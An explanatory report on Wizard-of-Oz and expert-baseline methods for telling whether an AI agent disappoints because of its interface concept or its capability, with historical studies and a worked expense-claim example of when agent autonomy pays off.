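# Human stand-in baselines for judging whether AI agents are worth their autonomy

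## What is a human stand-in for an AI agent, and what is it meant to find out?

A human stand-in is a person who takes the place of an AI system in a test. Researchers use one to learn whether a system disappoints because the idea is poor or because the AI is not yet good enough. Designers were already hiding people behind pretend computers in the 1960s, and the practice now applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks for a user.

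A company might buy an agent to file expense claims. An employee uploads receipts and types a line about the trip, and the agent reads the receipts, picks the cost categories, fills in the company's form and submits it. Three months later, most of the staff have gone back to doing the form themselves. One complains that the agent filed a client dinner as staff entertainment. Another found that explaining the trip took longer than filling in the form. The manager who bought the agent can't tell what went wrong. Expense claims may be a bad thing to delegate, because half of what the form asks for is known only to the traveller. Or delegation may be fine and the model misreads receipts, in which case a better model will fix the problem. The manager should cancel the contract in the first case and wait for the upgrade in the second, but the complaints are consistent with either explanation.

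The manager could then put an experienced bookkeeper behind the same chat window without telling the staff. If the staff still go back to the form, a better model would probably not have kept them using the chat. If they stay, the idea was sound, and the manager can start examining the model closely.

### Agent, capability, interface concept, autonomy

Researchers and companies do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two developers' definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes doing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a simpler definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code. This report uses what these definitions have in common, that an AI agent is a system that uses an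 AI model to take actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal set by a user.

Capability is how well the performer, human or model, can do the task with the tools it has. The interface concept is the proposed way of working between user and agent: what the user hands over, how the user asks for it, and when the agent reports back or asks. For autonomy the definition comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*: the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. (A rule about when to ask belongs to the interface concept as well as to autonomy. Autonomy gets its own name because a developer can take out the approval step and leave everything else about the way of working alone.)

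Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Swapping the model changes capability. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had seven models build business agents from scratch. Each model interviewed a simulated customer, explored the customer's systems, wrote an agent and submitted it for testing on fresh data. With the same scaffolding (the software that wraps a model and gives it tools), Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 39.9%, using the worst result from three builds for each test item.

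*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses the image generator DALL-E 2 to show how an interface can limit performance. It rates DALL-E 2 "expert" in principle, because the model draws better than most people, but perhaps only "competent" in practice, because most people find it too hard to write the prompts that bring out its best work. An easier way of asking would improve what users get from the same model. An agent also has an interface to its tools, which researchers can vary separately. The experiments in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) fix the model, the task, the failure and the budget, and change only what the tools expose to the agent. This tool interface is easy to confuse with the one the expense staff dislike, but they are different.

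A setting can change how much autonomy an agent has. In August 2026, Anthropic switched the default of its programming agent for most individual and team subscribers from asking before each action to acting under an automated check (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users who prefer the prompts can switch back without changing models.

### The hidden wizard and the open expert

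In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden researcher, called the wizard, produces some or all of the behaviour of what participants usually believe is a computer system. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) describes one such study with 20 users of agents that click and scroll through ordinary websites. In 90-minute sessions, participants sent chat messages to what looked like such an agent, but a researcher was carrying out their requests. They worked through six tasks that involved booking a holiday rental or shopping online. The team had written ambiguity, errors and high-risk moments into the tasks, which is far easier when a person plays the agent, because no one can control when a live model makes mistakes. Participants were told at the end that a person had been playing the agent.

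Disguising the human as an agent can take some technical setup. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the wizard joined each participant's video call under the name "Agent" with the camera off and typed messages into a web page, and speech software read them aloud in a synthetic voice.

A wizard can help to find out whether people would be better off working this way if the system behind the interface were good at the job. Liang and colleagues open with an invented designer, Mei, whom a coffee shop has hired to work out how an agent should place customers' orders. Mei can't decide whether the agent should keep asking the customer, place the order and send a summary afterwards, or do something in between. With a wizard, Mei could try all of these before any model could place the order reliably. The wizard should be good at the job, but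 not in ways that no software could match, so a bounded wizard follows rules about what the simulated system may know, understand or do.

*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of how work at a leading conference on human-computer interaction uses language models, questions whether a wizard is still worth using now that a prototype with a real model takes so little effort. It adds that even the best wizard is an imperfect proxy for machine intelligence. The doubt seems right for many design questions, but it is weaker in the expense case. The company already has a working system, in which both possible faults appear mixed together, and a competent wizard removes one of them.

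In an expert baseline, skilled people openly do the tasks set for the AI, and researchers measure how well they do and how long they take. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and sound to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for success and for speed. Out of roughly 460 attempts, it kept 286 successful ones and dropped failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and attempts on tasks outside its selection. The resulting "human time" for a task therefore describes only people who completed it successfully.

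An expert baseline shows how far the model's performance is from a competent person's, and whether a competent person can do the task at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives both as reasons why every benchmark should have one, since some benchmark tasks turn out to be ambiguous or impossible. It also recommends people with real expertise over casual online workers. Suppose the expense agent gets 80 claims in 100 right. If bookkeepers with the same receipts and form get 97, the model is weak. If they get 82, the problem is the receipts, and no model will do much better. The manager can't learn from either figure whether the staff want to hand over their claims, because no user takes part in the measurement.

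A benchmark score gives only the 80, which isn't enough to settle either matter. The score may also depend on the scaffolding (the software around the model) as well as the model itself. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7% when their scaffolding included a routine for testing and improving its own work, 55.7% without that routine, and 59.1% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's product. The comparison with Claude Code is not quite fair, because it used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

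Users can also be unhappy with an agent that scores well. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use two commercial agents to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend 2,000 dollars on their own development. The researchers had picked doable tasks and the participants mostly completed them, so the completion rate would have looked good. Yet participants misjudged what the agents could do, had little reason to trust them, could not work in their own style and received too many messages, and the agents were poor at judging their own limits. Because the study aimed to find such difficulties, it had no group working without an agent and cannot show whether anyone would have planned a better holiday alone. It also had no human stand-in, so it cannot show how many of the difficulties would remain with a more able performer in the agent's place.

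### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues classify an agent's autonomy by what the user still has to do. To show that autonomy need not depend on capability, they imagine one agent given the same request each time, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes. The right-hand column below applies the same roles to the expense agent.

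| Level and role | The research request | An expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand. | The employee fills in the form and the agent suggests a category. |
| 2. Collaborator | The two share a plan. The agent reads reports, the user analyses data, and the user can take over at any point. | The agent enters the receipts, the employee writes the justifications. |
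| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks which literature to explore further. | The agent prepares the claim and asks what the dinner was for. |
| 4. Approver | The agent comes back only for a password, a blocked step or a consequential decision. | The agent completes the claim and waits for a yes before submitting. |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its log or switch it off. | The agent submits the claim and the employee can look it up later. |

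Levels 3 (consultant) and 4 (approver) are the easiest to mix up. When the report needs a format, the agent asks a consultant what the report should be like, but asks an approver to accept or refuse a format it has already chosen. Refusing takes attention, and Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop giving it. Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts gives that worry some support, though most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands.

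### Does autonomy come with capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a highly capable agent consult the user before every step, or let a limited one run unattended on a small, well-defined job. If they are right, a capability benchmark can't show how autonomous an agent is. They propose measuring autonomy separately, with assisted evaluations that look for the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed. They also propose autonomy certificates, which would cap an agent's level of autonomy.

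Morris and colleagues tie autonomy more closely to capability. They rank AI by performance and generality on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and hold that higher levels of autonomy become available as capability rises. Their top level, a fully autonomous "AI as an Agent", becomes likely only with systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. In 2023 they listed it as not yet unlocked. In 2025, Feng and colleagues already named systems at their own top level, including The AI Scientist, a program for automated research.

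The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues state that capability unlocks autonomy without determining it, and that the right level may be lower than the highest possible. Their table also concerns when a way of working can succeed, whereas Feng and colleagues classify what the user does, however badly things turn out. A user can let even a poor expense agent submit claims without being asked. The accounts still differ on how much ability an agent needs for that to go well, though a narrow enough job may not take much.

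Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), at the oil company ExxonMobil, take a middle position in *Separating Capability from Permission*. In their scheme, an assessment of capability sets a ceiling on the agent's autonomy, and a separate decision about risk, accountability and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions sets the permitted level beneath it. They point out that organisations already treat people this way, requiring a signature before some tasks that an employee could do alone.

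The limited evidence on actual use suggests treating an agent's capability and its autonomy separately. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run with no manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose above 40% by 750 sessions. The very longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without the jumps at each new model that one would expect if capability alone were driving it. These figures come from one company and cover one product whose user base was changing fast, and the length of a stretch is a rough proxy for autonomy. Still, habit and settings evidently account for some of an agent's autonomy.

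### When an agent is worth its autonomy

An agent is worth its autonomy if the user is better off when it acts unasked than when it asks, after counting the errors and the risks. This compares two ways of running the same performer, so it doesn't show whether the user should have delegated the task in the first place or whether a person would have done it better.

Suppose an employee has ten claims a month and spends three minutes checking each one before the agent submits it, or 30 minutes in total. The agent gets one claim in 20 wrong, which averages one error every two months. Assume that checking catches every error and that fixing one takes no time. If an uncaught error takes 40 minutes of emails with the finance department to resolve, letting the agent submit claims unchecked takes up 20 minutes a month on average, and the employee saves ten minutes by dropping the checks. If an error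 takes two hours to resolve, the average rises to 60 minutes a month and the checks are worth keeping. The break-even point is an hour per error. An employee who clicks "approve" without reading gets no protection from the approval step and would save only a few seconds by dropping it.

Averages like these leave out rare disasters, such as a claim that looks like fraud, and they suit actions that people can reverse. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where people can roll them back, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant.

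If the bookkeeper is behind the chat window again and gets one claim in 100 wrong, the staff would lose an average of 12 minutes a month by letting the bookkeeper submit claims without asking, even if each error takes up two hours. Checking the claims would take 30 minutes a month. The staff would be right to waive the checks for the bookkeeper but keep them for the model, even though the interface, the task and the time lost per error are the same.

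## What have Wizard-of-Oz studies shown about systems that did not yet exist?

Some of the systems that hidden people once simulated now exist, so Wizard-of-Oz predictions about them can be checked. The best test case is a typewriter that takes dictation. In 1983 a team at IBM predicted from a simulation that people would probably compose letters with one at least as efficiently as by the usual methods. Real dictation products of the 1990s fell well short of that. A 2020 comparison did find that composing text on a phone was faster by speech than by typing, but half the participants still preferred to type.

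### Kelley's calendar

Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the method's name around 1980 as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, where he played the part of a computer program from behind a curtain. Others in the same laboratory had already run similar studies under the name "experimenter in the loop". According to Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, the new name probably came from Kelley's answer to a question at a seminar. Someone asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter, and Kelley said it would be just like what happened to Dorothy, who discovers in the story that an ordinary man is working the wizard's controls.

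*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (1984) describes how Kelley built a calendar program that people could address in ordinary English. He used a human wizard to develop it and then phased the wizard out. He interviewed 23 professionals about how they kept their appointments and wrote the functions that store and change entries. Then he ran sessions in which he did all the language understanding himself, and he used what those participants typed to write a first, crude language processor.

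In the next sessions, with 15 people, Kelley stepped in only when that processor made a mistake. After each session he added the words and phrases it had missed, then reran difficult messages from earlier sessions to make sure he hadn't broken anything. The first participant's session added 55 words to the dictionary, and the second added 22 more. After about ten sessions there was little left to add.

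Finally, six new people used the program with no hidden human helping. They stored 87 appointments. Three were stored incorrectly, all because one person typed times without a colon, so the program was right 97% of the time. The figure falls to 86% if errors also include mistakes users caught, entries the program failed to complete and those it got right only after prompting the user. Kelley wasn't sure that prompting should count as an error, since a competent secretary would have asked too.

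So a Wizard-of-Oz study can lead to a working system, at least for a subject as narrow as appointments. The final test did not compare the calendar with a paper diary, so it did not show whether the calendar was worth having. There was some reason to doubt that it was, because many of the people Kelley interviewed needed to use their calendars in different places, and his program ran on a terminal connected to a mainframe.

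### The listening typewriter

At IBM, John Gould and his colleagues compared an imaginary machine with what people already used. The machine was a "listening typewriter" that would put a speaker's words on a screen as they came. In *Composing Letters with a Simulated Listening Typewriter* (Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz, 1983), people composed letters by speaking into a microphone, and a skilled typist in another room typed what they said into a terminal. The words appeared one at a time on the speaker's screen, which, as Green and Wei-Haas explain, strengthened the illusion of a machine. Saying "nuts" erased the last word, and "nuts 5" erased the last five.

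Making this machine worse on purpose was the important step. Its vocabulary was 1,000 words in some conditions, 5,000 in others and unlimited in the rest. The computer checked the typist's words against the simulated vocabulary before showing them. Some people had to pause after every word, which makes recognition much easier for a computer, while others could speak continuously. Participants also composed letters by handwriting and by ordinary dictation.

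By varying the limits of the machine that the typist simulated, the team learned which shortcomings people could tolerate. Simulating only a perfect machine would have shown just whether people liked a product that no one was close to selling. Some versions were at least as good as handwriting and dictating, even for first-time users. The team concluded that a machine that needed pauses between words could still be useful if its vocabulary was large. Years before they could build either, speech engineers had reason to think that a bigger vocabulary might matter more than continuous speech.

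A skilled typist makes fewer mistakes than any speech recogniser of the time would have made, so the simulation was flattering in that respect. But it also limited how fast people could dictate. Newell, Arnott and Dye (1987) pointed out in *A Full Speed Speech Simulation of Speech Recognition Machines* that a good typist manages 60 to 70 words a minute, while people normally speak at 150 to 200. Anyone dictating to the hidden typist had to slow down because of the typist's speed, which had nothing to do with speech recognition.

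Newell's group, at the University of Dundee, replaced the typist with a trained operator of a Palantype, a shorthand keyboard built for recording speech word for word. A computer converted the shorthand into ordinary spelling with hardly any delay. The group also planned to add errors so that the simulation would be only as accurate as a real speech recogniser.

### Was the forecast right?

Murray, Arnott and colleagues, in *Experiments with a Fullspeed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (1990), report what happened once the typist's speed limit was gone. Very little improved. In the first experiment people composed at 7.9 words a minute, counting only words in the finished text, which was slower than in the IBM study. Only 38% of the words they spoke ended up in the document. They rated the system worse than writing by hand. (Those who knew about the hidden operator liked it better than those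 who thought they were talking to a machine.)

The group suspected that people were dictating one or two words at a time because the editing commands were so poor that they dreaded going back. In the second experiment, it told 22 students to ignore any errors, and for one document it also made correcting them impossible. Without editing, the students slowed from 27 words a minute to 21.5, although the group's explanation implied that they would speed up. They were apparently taking more care to avoid mistakes.

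Later experiments changed one part of the system after another. The table gives the speeds that Murray and colleagues measured. The tasks and participants differed between experiments, so comparisons are safest within a single experiment.

| Experiment | Way of composing | Words a minute in the finished text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple editing, 22 people | Handwriting | 17.9 |
| | Speech | 10.9 |
| Editing by spoken English commands, 5 people | Speech | 4.6 |
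| Moving the cursor, 6 people | Speech, cursor moved by voice | 5.11 |
| | Speech, cursor moved by mouse | 6.02 |
| | Speech, cursor moved by touch screen | 7.85 |
| Speech added to an ordinary editor, 2 people | Without speech | 13.9 |
| | With speech | 12.8 |

The 10.9 words a minute for speech is close to what the IBM team had found with people new to dictation. But the handwriting speed of 17.9 words a minute was well above anything people had achieved with the IBM machine, whereas the IBM team had found speech and handwriting about equal. The Dundee students were summarising documents while the IBM office workers were composing letters, and a summary probably takes less thought per word. Much of the disagreement about whether the listening typewriter was any good therefore seems to come from the handwriting speed it was compared with.

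Faster recognition helped so little in the Dundee experiments because participants spent most of their time editing. In the last experiment, 11 people tried the speech system and three other ways of composing, including their usual word processor. Speech was clearly the slowest. Most participants dictated a draft and then corrected it, spending about 5 minutes on dictation and 17 on editing, so doubling the speed of dictation would have saved them only about two and a half minutes out of 22. They made about 44 edits per document by voice, compared with fewer than 15 in a simple keyboard editor.

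Part of this trouble came from the simulation. The hidden operator only turned speech into text, and in the experiments with spoken English commands, a real program had to interpret instructions such as "Capitalise the first letter of the second paragraph". It parsed 87.6% of them correctly. A human secretary would have understood more, so the experiments can't show how people would have managed with a system that also understood their commands well. But both beginners and experienced computer users found it hard to describe a place in a text by voice, and a better parser would not have helped much with that.

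The five retired executives composed slowly, at 4.6 words a minute, but their average rating of the system rose over the sessions from "a little better than writing" to "better than writing". The three who completed all ten sessions enjoyed the challenge of mastering it. Murray and colleagues warned that performance might matter much more to people using such a system for real work. They expected people to accept a speech-only typewriter only where their hands had to stay free, and thought it would need to recognise more than 95% of words.

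Real recognisers reached about that level in the laboratory soon afterwards. Cohen and Oviatt (1994), in *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, cite systems from 1993 with a 5,000-word vocabulary and a word error rate of 5%. That vocabulary was the same size as the middle one in the IBM study, and speakers did not have to pause between words. However, these systems were recognising sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*, whereas someone composing a letter hesitates and starts again. When fighter pilots tried spoken controls, correcting the errors took more effort than speech saved once accuracy fell below 90%.

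The dictation products that followed disappointed people. *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020) summarises a 1999 experiment in which participants used three dictation systems to write replies and copy extracts from novels. They were slower and made more errors than when typing, and overwhelmingly disliked all three systems.

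Foley and colleagues then ran the comparison again with the speech recognition on a 2018 phone. Each of 28 participants saw sets of three small pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and composed a sentence that connected them. This took 20.8 seconds on average with speech and 29.2 with the touchscreen keyboard. People spent about 11 seconds getting ready to speak and 5 getting ready to type, but entering the sentence then took 8 seconds by speech and 24 by keyboard.

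Even so, 14 of them preferred typing for this task and 12 preferred speech. When the same people only had to copy sentences, 27 preferred speech. Several said that speaking forced them to work out the whole sentence in advance, while typing let them change it as they went along. Many also found it awkward to talk to a phone in front of others. The Dundee group, whose participants all worked alone in an office, had warned that other people's presence might put users off.

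Foley and colleagues doubt that findings from simulated speech recognition carry over to real systems. Their doubt is reasonable for the main forecast, which took decades to come true and then did so for single sentences on a phone, where typing is slow. The more detailed findings have held up better. Murray and colleagues identified correcting text by voice as the problem and recommended adding a mouse or a touch screen, and participants in the 2020 experiment dictated their sentences but corrected them by touch.

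### Turvy and the bounded wizard

The IBM team could limit its typist with a word list because a computer could enforce it. A wizard playing a system that learns is harder to limit, since a person can't stop understanding things. Maulsby, Greenberg and Mander (1993), in *Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz*, solved this problem for Turvy, an imaginary assistant for repetitive editing. A user would work through one or two examples, pointing at the text and talking about it, and Turvy would do the rest.

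Before any user tried Turvy, the team wrote a formal model of what such a program could plausibly detect, infer and communicate. The team's experience building programs that learn from demonstrations helped it set realistic limits. Turvy could work with words, punctuation and formatting but had no concept of an author or a title. If a user mentioned "the author's name", the wizard had to treat the phrase as a label for a pattern still to be found, such as the word before the first comma, even though he knew which word was the name.

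The team distinguished 32 kinds of instruction and had participants teach Turvy six editing tasks. In one of the harder tasks, every entry in a bibliography needed a short heading made from the author's surname and the year. An exchange went roughly like this. The user made one heading by hand and asked Turvy to do the next. The wizard, speaking as Turvy, described the pattern he would look for and asked whether it was right. He worked down the list until an entry did not fit, then stopped and asked what to do. The user corrected that entry and explained the difference, and the wizard carried on with the amended rule.

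All the users came up with much the same commands. They also copied Turvy's way of describing text, so a designer could teach people the agent's language by having it talk. They taught Turvy simple tasks easily and complicated ones with reasonable effort. But they rarely mentioned which features of the text mattered, such as "it's always the word before the comma", until the wizard asked, so a real Turvy would have to ask as well.

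The wizard had kept to a model that a programmer could implement, so these findings were directly useful to someone building the program. Maulsby and Witten later described a working learner, Cima, in *Teaching Agents to Learn* (1997).

Turvy's wizard is a clear example of a bounded wizard. In his first simulation, Kelley was closer to a free wizard, who uses whatever human understanding he has. His participants got the impression that the program understood English as well as a person would. A free wizard is useful for finding out what people ask for when nothing holds them back, which Kelley needed to know to fill his dictionary. But users who are delighted with a free wizard may be delighted with abilities that the product will never have.

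The bookkeeper behind the expense chat might see only the uploaded receipts and the line about the trip, and be allowed one question per claim. Looking anything up or drawing on memories of earlier claims would be against the rules. An unrestricted bookkeeper with ten years at the company would recognise the names at the dinner as clients and file the expense correctly without asking. If the staff liked the unrestricted bookkeeper but gave up on the restricted one, the manager would learn that the chat needs knowledge of the company's clients. Access to the client list might provide that, but a model that reads receipts better would not.

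The rules that limit a bounded wizard rest on a guess about technology, and that guess can become outdated. In 1993 it was sensible to assume that a program would have no concept of an author. A current language model can pick out the surname in most bibliography entries without help, so it matters much less today that users fail to mention the comma. The finding that people copy an agent's way of talking does not depend on that guess and is more likely to hold.

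Guesses about a future system can also be too generous. The Dundee operator got about 95% of words right at full speaking speed, which Newell and colleagues considered substantially better than any automatic recogniser of the foreseeable future. People struggled even with a stand-in that good, which is evidence against the idea itself. If they had liked it, the designer would have had to repeat the test with more errors before promising anything.

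### The wizard's own tools

Equipment limits a wizard as well as rules. The typist's keyboard capped the speed of the IBM machine, though nobody had chosen that limit, and equipment can also affect a simulation in less obvious ways. Green and Wei-Haas describe how ten teams of students at the University of Michigan designed a home banking system. Most teams used a kit of two linked personal computers, one for the customer and one for the wizard. The wizard could type replies or send prepared ones with a single key, which kept the answers quick enough to pass for a computer's.

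The prepared replies limited the wizard, who could answer quickly only in ways the team had foreseen. Wizards could improvise replies during a session but rarely did, and the improvised replies were often wrong. The setup also caused faults. If the wizard and the customer typed at the same time, their letters were interleaved on both screens. Wizards sometimes forgot to press the return key, so the customer waited for a reply that had never been sent.

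Several teams found that two wizards did better than one, because the second could look up the right reply and note problems. Customers trying a proposed banking system could not tell whether a delay came from the system or from a student wizard searching a code sheet. A team that blamed the design for these delays might have redesigned a good menu.

The same confusion can arise when a hidden person plays a modern agent. Suppose the bookkeeper has to copy each figure from one window to another and takes eight minutes on a claim that software would finish in one. Staff who give up on the chat may be objecting to the wait. Before concluding that delegating claims is a bad idea, the manager could give the bookkeeper better software, or have staff leave their claims overnight so speed no longer matters.

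### Scripts, free experts and language models

Researchers now often use wizards to explore how an AI system should behave towards its users. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, a wizard joined video calls under the name "Agent" and helped mechanical designers use generative design software, which produces shapes to meet requirements that the designer enters. Designers tend to leave requirements out and then struggle to judge the results, so the team wanted to know whether an agent could get them to think more carefully.

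The study tried two kinds of wizard. In some sessions, the wizard followed a set strategy, such as asking questions to make the designer reflect. In others, an experienced designer gave whatever help seemed useful. Some of the 20 participants had no support, and those with support produced more feasible designs.

The unsupported group makes this study more informative about value than most. Comparison with that group suggests that this general kind of help improves the work, and the comparison between strategies gives some idea of how much depends on an expert's judgement. If scripted questions do nearly as well as an unscripted expert, the idea is promising, because software can ask scripted questions. But 20 people divided among several conditions make very small groups, and the differences between strategies could easily be chance. Even if a scripted agent is more feasible, the designer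 may not want it around every day. A printed list of the same questions might have worked as well, but no group used one.

A wizard can now also get help from a language model. For example, a researcher might play an assistant that offers help with a data dashboard before the user asks, and have a model draft some of the messages. The model can draft a paragraph about a chart much faster than a person can, which reduces the old problem of wizards responding slowly, and its wording will resemble a real product's.

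Using a model also changes who is being tested, because participants respond to the combined work of a researcher who picks the moment to step in and corrects the message, and a model that writes it. They may welcome a suggestion because the researcher timed it well, which a real assistant would have to do by itself. They may also dislike a suggestion because of how the model wrote it, in which case a human wizard working without a model would have given the idea a better chance.

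A researcher could remove some of the doubt about a mixed wizard by logging who decided to send each message, who wrote the first draft and what the researcher changed. If users accepted the unedited drafts as readily as the corrected ones, the model could probably do the writing alone. The log would not show whether the model could also decide when to step in. To test that, the researcher could let the model make that decision in half the sessions while a person still wrote the messages.

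## How can the value of an interface be separated from the ability behind it?

The manager with the disappointing expense agent can compare three arrangements: the form staff used to fill in themselves, the chat window with a bookkeeper hidden behind it, and the same window with the model behind it. Two subtractions then split the model's result into a part due to the idea of a chat window and a part due to the model. There is no standard notation for this, but a few symbols make it easier to see what does and doesn't follow from such a test.

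### Concept value and capability gap

Let U(p, i, a) be the value to the user when performer p works behind interface i at autonomy level a. The performer is either an expert, e, or a model, m. U0 is the value of the existing way of working, which for the expense staff means filling in the form by hand. The unit can be minutes or money, as long as it stays the same throughout.

The user's gain from the model is U(m, i, a) − U0. Adding the expert's result and subtracting it again changes nothing, so

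U(m, i, a) − U0 = (U(e, i, a) − U0) − (U(e, i, a) − U(m, i, a)).

The first bracket on the right is the concept value, which is how much users gain over their old way of working when an expert does the work behind the interface. The second is the capability gap, which is how much they lose when the model replaces the expert. The model's gain is therefore the concept value minus the capability gap.

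The time an agent saves staff equals the time an expert would save them through the same interface (the concept value) minus the gap between the expert and the model. This is true by definition, but it is useful because a trial of the model measures only the time the agent saves. If staff gain nothing from the agent, the concept value and the gap might both be zero or both be 40 minutes, and only a test with an expert can show which. The expert and the model must have the same interface and the same autonomy. If a bookkeeper standing in for the model can phone the employee and the model can't, the measured gap includes the value of being able to call.

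Now let a be 0 when the performer waits for approval and 1 when it acts unasked. The value of autonomy for performer p is

A(p) = U(p, i, 1) − U(p, i, 0).

U0 does not appear, so an agent can be worth its autonomy and still be worse than the form. Writing G(a) for the capability gap at autonomy a, the expert's value of autonomy and the model's differ by

A(e) − A(m) = G(1) − G(0).

The extra value of autonomy with the expert, compared with the model, equals the amount by which removing the approval step widens the gap between expert and model.

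### An invented expense claim

Suppose the claim is for a long trip abroad and takes the employee 60 minutes by hand. Every number here is invented. Instructing the agent takes 5 minutes and reviewing its approval requests takes 15. An error adds 20 minutes to the employee's work if approval catches it and 100 minutes if it doesn't. Assume approval catches every error. The bookkeeper gets 5% of claims wrong and the model gets 40% wrong.

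With approvals, a claim handled by the bookkeeper takes the employee an average of 5 + 15 + 0.05 × 20 = 21 minutes. Without approvals, it takes 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10 minutes. The same calculations for the model give 28 minutes with approvals and 45 without.

| Minutes of the employee's time per claim | With approvals | Acting alone | Value of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 21 | 10 | +11 |
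| Model | 28 | 45 | −17 |
| Capability gap | 7 | 35 | |
| Concept value, compared with 60 by hand | 39 | 50 | |
| The model's gain over doing it by hand | 32 | 15 | |

Letting an agent submit claims unasked is a sound idea, since it saves the employee 11 minutes a claim when a bookkeeper stands in for the agent. This model isn't ready for it and would add 17 minutes to the employee's work on each claim. These effects differ by 28 minutes, so the capability gap between the bookkeeper and the model grows by the same amount, from 7 minutes to 35, when claims can be submitted unasked.

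The approval step hides most of the model's weakness. The model makes eight times as many errors as the bookkeeper, but the employee loses only 7 minutes by using it instead, because approval cuts the time lost to each error from 100 minutes to 20. A manager who tested the model only with approvals might think it nearly as good as a bookkeeper and drop the approvals. Comparing the unsupervised model with the form wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the model's 45 minutes is still better than the form's 60.

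The result depends heavily on approvals catching every error. If tired employees catch only half of them, a claim handled by the model takes 44 minutes with approvals, and autonomy adds one minute instead of 17. The approvals would then hardly be worth keeping, even though the model would be no better.

### What the possible results suggest

| With the expert | With the model | What the manager might do |
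|---|---|---|
| Users gain nothing | Users gain nothing | Drop the idea or redesign the interface |
| Users gain | Users gain nothing | Keep the idea and look for a better model |
| Users gain, and gain more when it acts alone | Users gain, but less when it acts alone | Use the model with approvals and test again after an upgrade |
| Users gain, and gain more when it acts alone | The same | Let the model act alone, if the rare large losses are bearable |
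| Users gain, but less when it acts alone | The same | Keep the approvals, even for a much better model |
| Users gain nothing | Users gain | Go by the model, which has some advantage the expert lacked |

The invented claim falls in the third row. In the fifth row, users are worse off even when an expert acts without approvals, a result that is easy to mistake for the work of a weak performer. Suppose the employee's message never mentions who came to dinner, so the bookkeeper gets 30% of claims wrong. A claim now takes 26 minutes with approvals and 35 without. In this example, approvals save time once errors exceed about 19% of claims, and a more able performer wouldn't get below that rate because the message doesn't say who the guests were.

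Changing the interface could help. If the agent asked "who was at the dinner?" and the employee took 2 minutes to answer, the bookkeeper's error rate might return to 5%, and a claim would take 12 minutes with no approval. This new interface would have its own concept value, so the manager would have to test it separately. Some losses will remain after any redesign, though. A person who enjoys choosing presents loses something when an agent chooses them, even if it chooses well.

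### If an expert adds nothing, will better AI?

Researchers sometimes use skilled people to stand in for better future models. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) describes a study in which five hired customer-support professionals played a travel-booking agent, so that the findings would still hold as AI improved. The same reasoning can support the more pessimistic conclusion that if a professional behind the chat window doesn't help, no future model will.

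By the identity, this follows if the concept value is zero or less, the future model's capability gap is zero or more, and the future model has the same interface. Any of these conditions could be false.

A test may find no gain because it was unable to find one. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) gives an example from a simulated stock market that switches between hidden states such as boom and crisis. The measure was the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility. An investor who always knew the true state, but could only switch between two fixed portfolios, beat the best fixed mixture of them by 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.08. With a separate portfolio for each state, the same knowledge was worth 0.28. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that knowing the state was nearly worthless. Similarly, a trial that uses only taxi receipts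 can't show how much a bookkeeper would save on a three-week trip in four currencies.

Users may also have given the expert too little information. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) notes that people deal with machines differently than with other people, and that most Wizard-of-Oz studies lack a comparison group of users who know that a human is answering. It adds that the differences may shrink as assistants improve. Staff who expect a stupid program may type three words and leave out details a bookkeeper could have used. If they later come to trust such programs, they may write fuller requests, and the concept value would rise even though the interface had not changed.

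The weakest of the three assumptions is that the capability gap can't be negative. A model may serve the user better than the expert does, and on some narrow tasks it can. In *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding* (2014), Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues asked people to label small patches cut out of photographs. People got 72.2% right, while the software of the time got 77.4%. Mottaghi and colleagues treat human performance as a lower bound on what is possible, because it shows that a result can be reached but doesn't rule out a better one.

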